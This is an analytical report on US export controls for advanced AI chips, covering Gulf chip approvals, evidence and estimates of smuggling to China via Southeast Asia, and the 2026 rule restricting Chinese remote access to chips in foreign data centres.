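The November 2026 rule did not name any Gulf state, because exports to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman already required licences under Country Group D:4, and the UAE has its own arrangement. As a result, American companies now have more freedom in some of the newly named countries than in Saudi Arabia. Amazon can send AI servers to its own data centre in Jakarta if the seller reports the transaction, but it needs a licence to send them to Riyadh.

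The rule's end-use check for data centres with Chinese customers applies in the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H100s. Operators that already provide Chinese companies with more than that have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Being on the UAE's approved list does not exempt a company from end-use controls, so G42 would need permission too.

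BIS also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. The UAE has more to lose than most countries because it was just added to A:5.

The bigger uncertainty is political. Some members of Congress want tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China.

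### Leverage, money and American operators

Supporters of the approvals can point to what G42 did to get them. While it still needed American permission to buy chips, it removed Huawei equipment, sold Chinese investments and accepted Microsoft on its board. G42 would have had no reason to do so if the United States had flatly refused.

The bargain changed the company more than it changed the region. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks across the Gulf, which are still operating. It also describes powerful, cheap Chinese AI models that anyone can download. A Saudi company could run one on Nvidia's chips, so selling the hardware does not guarantee that Gulf customers will use American AI.

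The United States also loses some of its leverage after delivery. Washington can't easily take back 35,000 chips, but operators still need spare parts, software updates and, within a few years, replacements. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS another opportunity to set terms for G42. BIS has less influence over a buyer that has finished its data centres and plans no further purchases.

The argument for having American companies run most of the computing capacity is stronger, because operators such as Microsoft and Oracle answer to American courts and have large businesses at home to protect. The reported plan to give such companies four-fifths of the UAE's chips would have left G42 with a much smaller share. But BIS set no such ratio in the July rule, and G42 can now buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it.

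BIS also cites Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at over $1 trillion. It calls this foreign direct investment, but the figure probably includes shares and bonds, since Japan, the largest direct investor in official statistics, has invested less than that. The money may be good for American industry, but it has no bearing on whether a server in Abu Dhabi is secure.

### Concentration, verification and private interests

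Critics object to the size of the Gulf projects even if no chips are smuggled. BIS raised a similar objection to large foreign clusters in the AI Diffusion Rule. Whoever controls such a site has some power over the companies that depend on it. The UAE is also within range of Iranian missiles. Its promise to finance equal capacity in the United States limits the fall in the American share of computing power, but it does not protect a model trained in Abu Dhabi from theft or the servers there from attack.

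David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, dismissed the fear of smuggling in 2025. He said the newest servers come in two-ton racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count them. This is a good argument for large sites, since a missing rack in Abu Dhabi would be much easier to notice than a few servers resold by a small distributor.

Counting racks would not show who is using them, though. An inspector would need customer records and perhaps logs of the work the chips had done, and a dishonest operator could still hide a Chinese customer behind a company registered elsewhere. The reporting requirements therefore matter more than the number of chips. BIS may have negotiated good ones, but the public cannot check because they are unpublished.

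The President's family business makes that harder. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" also secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. She wants Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

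These transactions don't prove that anyone bought the change in policy. The Biden administration had already licensed chips for the UAE, and the war with Iran gave Washington other reasons to reward the country. But BIS singled out MGX for favourable review in one sentence of the rule and gave no reason specific to the company.

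## How much diversion to China has been shown, and through which countries?

Smugglers have taken some restricted AI chips to China. In 2025 a Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling them, and in December 2026 even Nvidia's chief executive said he believed smuggling was happening. The scale is much less certain. American and Singaporean prosecutors have brought cases over servers worth about $3 billion, most of which allegedly passed through South-East Asia. Researchers estimate that several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. But about 90% of the computing power in the publicly known cases comes from two cases that were still allegations in November 2026.

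These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China, such as those in Malaysia. Renting chips this way has generally been legal.

### American prosecutions

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the main public cases. Four of them led to American charges:

| Case | Charge | Quantity | Other places involved | Stage |
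|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Smuggling and unlawful exports | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Hong Kong | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Violating the Export Control Reform Act | About 1,600 chips | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Conspiring to violate export controls | 400 A100s, plus orders that the authorities stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
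| Super Micro employees | Smuggling AI servers to China | $2.5 billion of servers | Thailand, according to press reports | Charged, March 2026 |

The Hao Global case is the best evidence because the company and its owner admitted the offence, but the case is fairly small. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that reached China, fewer chips than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

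In the California and Florida cases, American companies allegedly sent chips to South-East Asia first. Prosecutors say ALX Solutions made at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. They say Janford Realtor was a front that never did any property business.

The Super Micro case is far larger than the other three combined. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and one of its co-founders is among the accused. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. They put a specific value only on the servers they say reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Those servers contained about 16,000 chips if they were typical of the whole $2.5 billion.

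The indictment doesn't name the buyer. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites press reports that it was a Bangkok company called OBON. He notes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. This makes it unlikely that all the servers stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't prove they went to China. Prosecutors similarly argue that the buyer had nowhere to put so many servers.

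### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's main case concerns servers that local companies bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 and valued the transactions at $390 million the following month. By Epoch AI's count, the servers contained about 15,600 H100s.

In *Nvidia chips case*, Chua (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026 and announced charges against four companies in July. Three of the companies belong to the Aperia Group, and the fourth is Luxuriate Your Life. According to the charges, Aperia's executives told suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The man behind Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. Some of the accused also face money-laundering charges, and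 police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

Grunewald writes that Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official Cloud Partners in South-East Asia, and that Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls as such, so prosecutors charged the buyers with lying to their suppliers, Dell and Super Micro. Prosecutors can win without proving where the servers ended up, so a conviction wouldn't necessarily show that the chips went to China. Investigators traced the servers from Singapore to Malaysia and said they most likely contained items under American export controls. Early in the case, Singapore's law minister said the government didn't know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

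In November 2026 Singapore also charged a Chinese executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, but the authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia's products.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the subject of the most prominent investigation. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

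ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to use the full force of the law against any crime Megaspeed had committed, but had announced no charges against it.

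The suspicion of smuggling rests mainly on an audit Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the American government's request. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Grunewald adds that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The 50,000 missing chips didn't prove diversion, since they could have been in other warehouses outside China. But Nvidia has an interest in finding them, since it sold many of them, and it hasn't published its count.

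Two people who know Alice Huang made a much larger allegation to The Information, saying she had helped arrange shipments into China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Epoch AI had found only about 157,000 chips in all known cases combined. Nobody has explained how many of the 240,000, if any, came from Megaspeed. A claim this large needs better support than two anonymous sources, though investigators could test it against shipping records.

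If Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, the headquarters test applied, and Nvidia and its partners could have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. C4ADS (2026), a report by a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

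House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators in the Megaspeed case and whether anyone halted the inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's statement accused neither Nvidia nor Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Neither the lawmakers' questions nor that statement shows where any chips are.

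### Seizures and investigations in Malaysia

Malaysia's home minister confirmed that police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025 but wouldn't say whether they had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the trade ministry and customs are also checking whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, sent any of its chips abroad.

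Malaysian customs officers have also intercepted servers. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that they seized 72 servers in June. The servers were listed as "computer components" and were about to leave for another Asian destination without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. Four months later, officers found another shipment, worth $12.2 million, under a similar false description. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that it was going from one Asian country to another.

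The authorities did not name the destination in either case. China is only a guess, though an obvious one, because few other places in Asia would give a trader a reason to hide AI servers. The seizures are stronger evidence about Malaysia, because officers could compare the servers themselves with the paperwork.

They also show that Malaysia enforces its permit rule at least some of the time. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called the country "a high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with starting to crack down (Senator Cotton's office, 2025).

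### Estimates of the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from the known cases and estimate how many others there are. They often express the result in H100-equivalents, counting each B200 as about 2.3.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 10% of training and 6% of inference capacity acquired that year |
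| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | Not given | Not given | 22% |

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, assumes two kinds of smuggling in its estimate. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers, buy larger quantities and send some of them on. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

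The method depends on how closely reported cases resemble unreported ones. Journalists tend to hear about unusually large deals, which would push the estimate up, while careful smugglers never appear in the data. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data "likely unreliable", and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

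Epoch AI estimated the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because some of its figures came from indictments.

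The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from Super Micro and 111,000 from Megaspeed. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model already allows for this possibility, so its final estimate would fall by less.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. If journalists and investigators have found half of it, the true quantity is twice the known amount, and if they have found a tenth, it is ten times. Epoch AI assumes a rate of about 25%, with a range of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. It based the central figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with smuggling two-tonne racks across borders.

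The estimates do not independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method to calculate sales in China. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, also gave Epoch AI feedback.

Estimates of the smuggled share of China's computing power are also hard to compare. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, puts it at 22%, according to 정 (2026), *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a Korean article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The institute's total includes chips rented abroad, which provide another 24% of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use. Without the rented chips, the smuggled share rises to about 29%, close to Epoch AI's estimate of a third.

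In *No Red Flags*, a report for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the ratio of power to chips in Humain's plans, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 480,000 chips, or more if many were older models that use less power. This is the same order of magnitude as the other estimates.

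Researchers' central estimates are plausible, but no one has shown that diversion on that scale has happened. Even Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 H100-equivalents is slightly more than all the known cases combined. The central estimates are also far above the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under licence since December 2025. If the true amount is even half of those estimates, smugglers have supplied China with much more computing power than licensed exports have.

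### What the trade figures show

The best trade evidence concerns Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling would explain the gap well. A smuggler has to mislead Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination but has no such reason to mislead Chinese customs, because China doesn't ban the sale of these chips. The false labels on the shipments seized in 2026 fit this pattern. At about $25,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap could amount to up to 130,000 chips.

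However, two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. If a server assembled in Penang reaches China through Hong Kong, China may count it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record it as an export to Hong Kong. The same customs heading also covers servers without AI chips. The figures are consistent with large-scale smuggling, but they don't show that any particular chip was smuggled.

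A rise in imports is even weaker evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and buyers had a reason to hurry because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May.

In shipping records, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These quantities are small, but the records show that the chips reached buyers in China. C4ADS says the true number is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips that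 the documents explicitly mentioned.

### Nvidia's revenue from Singapore

Nvidia's Singapore revenue is very weak evidence of smuggling, though people often cite it. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore. That would be a lot of hardware for such a small country, and members of Congress asked where it was going.

Most of the hardware that Nvidia billed to Singapore never went there. Nvidia recorded revenue by where it billed the customer, and an American company can order and pay through its Singapore office for servers that a factory in Taiwan ships to Texas. Nvidia said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue that year. In August 2025 it added that American customers accounted for over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there in the latest quarter.

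These figures don't rule out diversion through Singapore either. Two per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was $2.6 billion, more than six times the value of the transactions in the fraud case. The servers in that case came from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Nvidia would normally have billed a server maker or its supplier for the chips, perhaps in Taiwan or the United States, so the sale might not appear under Singapore. An investigator needs delivery records and serial numbers to find diverted chips.

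### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

For years Nvidia played down the problem. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted and that the newest systems were too big and heavy to smuggle. Tom's Hardware quoted him in an article about China's black market in Nvidia chips. By then, Singapore had charged three men, and several news organisations had interviewed people selling the chips in China.

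Huang changed his position at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, telling the chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Mollman (2026) quotes the remark slightly more fully in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

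The admission carries some weight because it went against Nvidia's commercial interests and his own earlier statements. But he was stating a belief, so the admission adds little to what is known about quantities or routes.

Huang conceded less about Nvidia's own conduct. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them or would do so. He also writes that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Both statements could be true even if customers were smuggling on a large scale. They also would not settle whether Nvidia broke the rules, because the EAR define "knowledge" broadly.

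### The evidence by country

Some cases appear under more than one country because the chips passed through several. The table gives the strongest kind of public evidence for each.

| Country | Strongest evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conviction | Hao Global's guilty plea over exports from Texas |
| Singapore | Charges | Aperia, Luxuriate Your Life and the 917 servers; also the Megaspeed investigation |
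| Malaysia | Charges in the United States | Alleged transit point in the ALX and Janford cases; also two seizures, police and customs investigations, and the gap in trade records |
| Thailand | Charges in the United States | Alleged transit point in the Janford case; press reports also name OBON as the buyer in the Super Micro case |
| Vietnam and India | Shipping records | Small shipments identified by C4ADS |
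| UAE | Press reporting | One unnamed source who spoke to Reuters in January 2025 |
| Indonesia | None found | Not in the cases that Epoch AI lists or the shipments that C4ADS identified |
| Brazil | None found | The same |

The evidence for diversion through the UAE is limited. A source told Reuters that organised smugglers were sending chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, but did not name an Emirati company or give a quantity.

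Some of the claims about South-East Asia are about renting chips, not smuggling them. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott names Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips remotely. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company was using Nvidia chips located in a data centre in Jakarta, Indonesia.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that BIS's new rule names five countries and describes them all as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". For Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, anyone can check that description against charges and court records. For Indonesia and Brazil, BIS may be relying on intelligence it can't publish, or predicting that smugglers will move there once the other routes become harder.

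## What if the chips stay abroad and the user is Chinese?

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without anyone smuggling it. It can rent the chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, send its data there and download the finished AI model. Until November 2026 this was usually legal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard renting out computing power as an export. A new section of the regulations, 744.24, now requires a licence when a data centre abroad supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

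### Why renting was not an export

In 2008 someone asked BIS how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer exported the results of its calculations, BIS would not normally treat the provider as the exporter.

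Under BIS's rules, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals was exporting those items. Americans also needed a licence for any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist missile work in a D:4 country or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

A lesser-known part of the opinion bears on the dispute over the new rule because it shows that BIS already thought it could restrict remote use by attaching conditions to the machine. Some computers had been exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. BIS said this restriction still applied if a cloud provider owned the computer, even though the cloud service was outside the EAR. It made an allowance for systems that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer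 was using.

Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of that program.

Treating the movement of a machine differently from its remote use could produce odd results. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that sending a machine to another company for repair or storage counts as an in-country transfer, because the recipient uses it for a new purpose. A data-centre operator could therefore need permission to send a server across town for repair, but not to let a Chinese company use its entire capacity remotely for a year.

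### Who has been renting, and how much

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training a model. They used about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips, which stayed in Malaysia. The company had rented the servers through a Malaysian-registered business with local directors.

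INF Tech, the Shanghai company with computing power in Jakarta, was to use a larger system. According to the Journal, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the system's 32 racks, which contained about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Indosat isn't Chinese, and Indonesia was not then a controlled destination, so the sale didn't need a licence unless the seller knew of a prohibited use, such as military intelligence.

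Tencent had an even larger arrangement in Japan, one of America's closest allies. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured most of the capacity of a site near Osaka with about 15,000 Blackwell chips, which belonged to the Japanese company Datasection. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani.

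These are press reports, based partly on unnamed sources, and ByteDance's figure was a plan. A New York Times analysis covers more sites. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newspaper found companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centres in the region. The count of 29 sites doesn't show how much of each site Chinese customers use. It could include a site used only by Australian customers if the company that built it has a Chinese customer elsewhere.

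The Institute for Progress estimates that all chips rented abroad supply 24% of the computing power Chinese AI companies use. BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### Earlier attempts to deal with renting

The headquarters test of October 2023 did not cover renting chips, and BIS asked the public whether it should restrict that too. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised against restricting what American cloud companies could offer Chinese customers. CSET argued that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud providers with data centres outside China. It underestimated the other cases, but a rule for American cloud companies alone would not have covered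 the Indonesian and Japanese hosts described above.

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners who trained certain large AI models. President Biden had ordered the reporting requirement the previous October. Officials would have learned who was renting computing power, but the proposal would not have stopped anyone from renting it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

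BIS came closer to a restriction in May 2025, in a policy statement it published when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company that would train AI models for customers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. But this was an interpretation of existing controls on weapons and military intelligence, so it applied only if the exporter also knew that the model would serve one of those purposes. A chip seller would rarely know that about a cloud company's customer.

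In its January 2026 rule, BIS began to restrict remote use of chips exported to China by setting customer-screening conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says these conditions are meant to keep out parties that are on American prohibited lists or have links to foreign militaries. For several months, a licensed data centre in Hangzhou therefore had to screen its remote customers more strictly than many data centres in Kuala Lumpur did.

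Congress tried to give BIS clearer authority. The CLOUD AI Act, a 2023 bill, would have restricted American support for remote use of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act followed, and would add remote access to the activities the Export Control Reform Act lets the government control. The House passed a version in 2024, which died in the Senate, and passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. That version had not become law by mid-November.

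The executive branch was also working on the problem by then. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that had drawn attention to the practice.

Nvidia acted too. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in early November that the company was requiring foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This is a poor measure of the risk, because a large provider could pass while earning 49% of its revenue in China from renting out tens of thousands of chips, while a small provider with 100 chips whose only tenant is Chinese would fail.

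On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to rent capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules. They feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead to new restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds that some had asked data-centre operators to reserve capacity, and that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. BIS released its rule on 15 November.

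The Commerce Department may not have wanted to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had resisted months of pressure from his department and others to act on chip exports and on Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who considers it unprecedented for the Treasury and the National Security Council to write a Commerce rule. He concludes that the White House forced Commerce to publish it.

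### What section 744.24 requires

BIS still controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers of the chips, and did not declare renting to be an export. It now requires a licence if the person exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips knows that they will supply too much computing power to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent there. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes this as narrowing BIS's earlier position without wholly overturning it.

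This is why data centres in the United States are unaffected. If Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Virginia, nothing is exported, and if the company then rents them to a customer in Shanghai, the 2009 opinion still applies. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap as well.

According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers items in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and the related .z entries, except for high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A Chinese company can still rent any number of H20s without triggering the section, because those chips fall just below the thresholds in 3A090.

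The other main provisions are:

- **Knowledge.** Awareness of a high probability counts. BIS expects chip sellers and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns or controls them indirectly. Operators that in 2009 didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality now have to find out where its parent company is run.
- **Direct or indirect access.** An operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a Singaporean reseller if it knows that the reseller's customer is in Beijing.
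- **Later changes of use.** A data centre may have bought its chips for local customers and signed a Chinese tenant two years later. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale.
- **No minimum American content.** A foreign-made product is normally outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for some destinations. Companies can't use that allowance here if they know of the prohibited use. A server maker in another country can't escape the rule by surrounding an American chip with enough foreign parts.

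BIS has presumed denial when a Chinese subsidiary wants to buy 1,000 H100s for its own data centre in Osaka. If a Japanese company wants to buy the same chips and rent them all to that subsidiary, BIS now reviews the application case by case, which is surprisingly generous. BIS may think a Japanese owner would be more likely to cooperate if BIS wanted to cut off the customer.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But servers that choose videos in the evening could train a language model overnight. The person who wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a cloud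 provider could not see which application a customer was running. If that is still true of a particular data centre, the operator has to rely largely on what the customer says.

### The threshold in chips

The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of computing power. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore supply Chinese companies with at most 757 H100s, or 333 B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each.

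| Chip | Most chips within the limit | Most eight-chip servers within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 333 | 41 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Four such racks are within the limit, but five are not.

All the deployments in the press reports would exceed it. The next table assumes eight H100s per server for the Malaysian case and the B200's TPP for the rest.

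| User and place | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | About 2,400 | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, near Osaka | Most of 15,000 | Up to 540 million | Up to 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. Read literally, the limit would cover a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second could do more than a hundred times as many calculations.

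### A data centre with one Chinese tenant

Take a Japanese operator that bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for a data centre in Osaka. A games company from Shenzhen rents 500 of them, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million. In March 2027 the games company asks for 300 more, which would bring its total TPP to 12.7 million.

| Arrangement | Does the operator need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The tenant keeps its 500 H100s | No |
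| The tenant expands to 800 | Yes |
| The tenant's Singapore subsidiary rents the 800 | Yes, because the parent is in Shenzhen |
| A Singaporean reseller rents the 800 for the tenant | Yes, if the operator knows or is aware of a high probability |
| The tenant uses the extra 300 only to recommend games to shoppers | Probably not |
| A German carmaker rents all 2,000 | No |

The size of the data centre makes no difference. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 500 H100s to the Shenzhen company without a licence, while an operator with 800 would need a licence to rent it all 800.

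The rule is less clear when two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but later to "an entity". The operator needs a licence if the limit applies to all such customers together, because their total is 12.7 million, but not if it applies to each one separately. The word "aggregate" in the threshold favours adding them up, and a cautious operator would do so.

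### Two linked sites

Now the operator puts 400 H100s for the Shenzhen company in Osaka and another 400 in Fukuoka. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the two sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

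If the operator's software sends each job to whichever site is free and keeps the same data at both, the sites are linked and the total is 12.7 million. If the sites have the same owner but run separate systems, they probably aren't linked. An ordinary internet connection can't be enough to link them, because then nearly every data centre in the world would be linked to every other.

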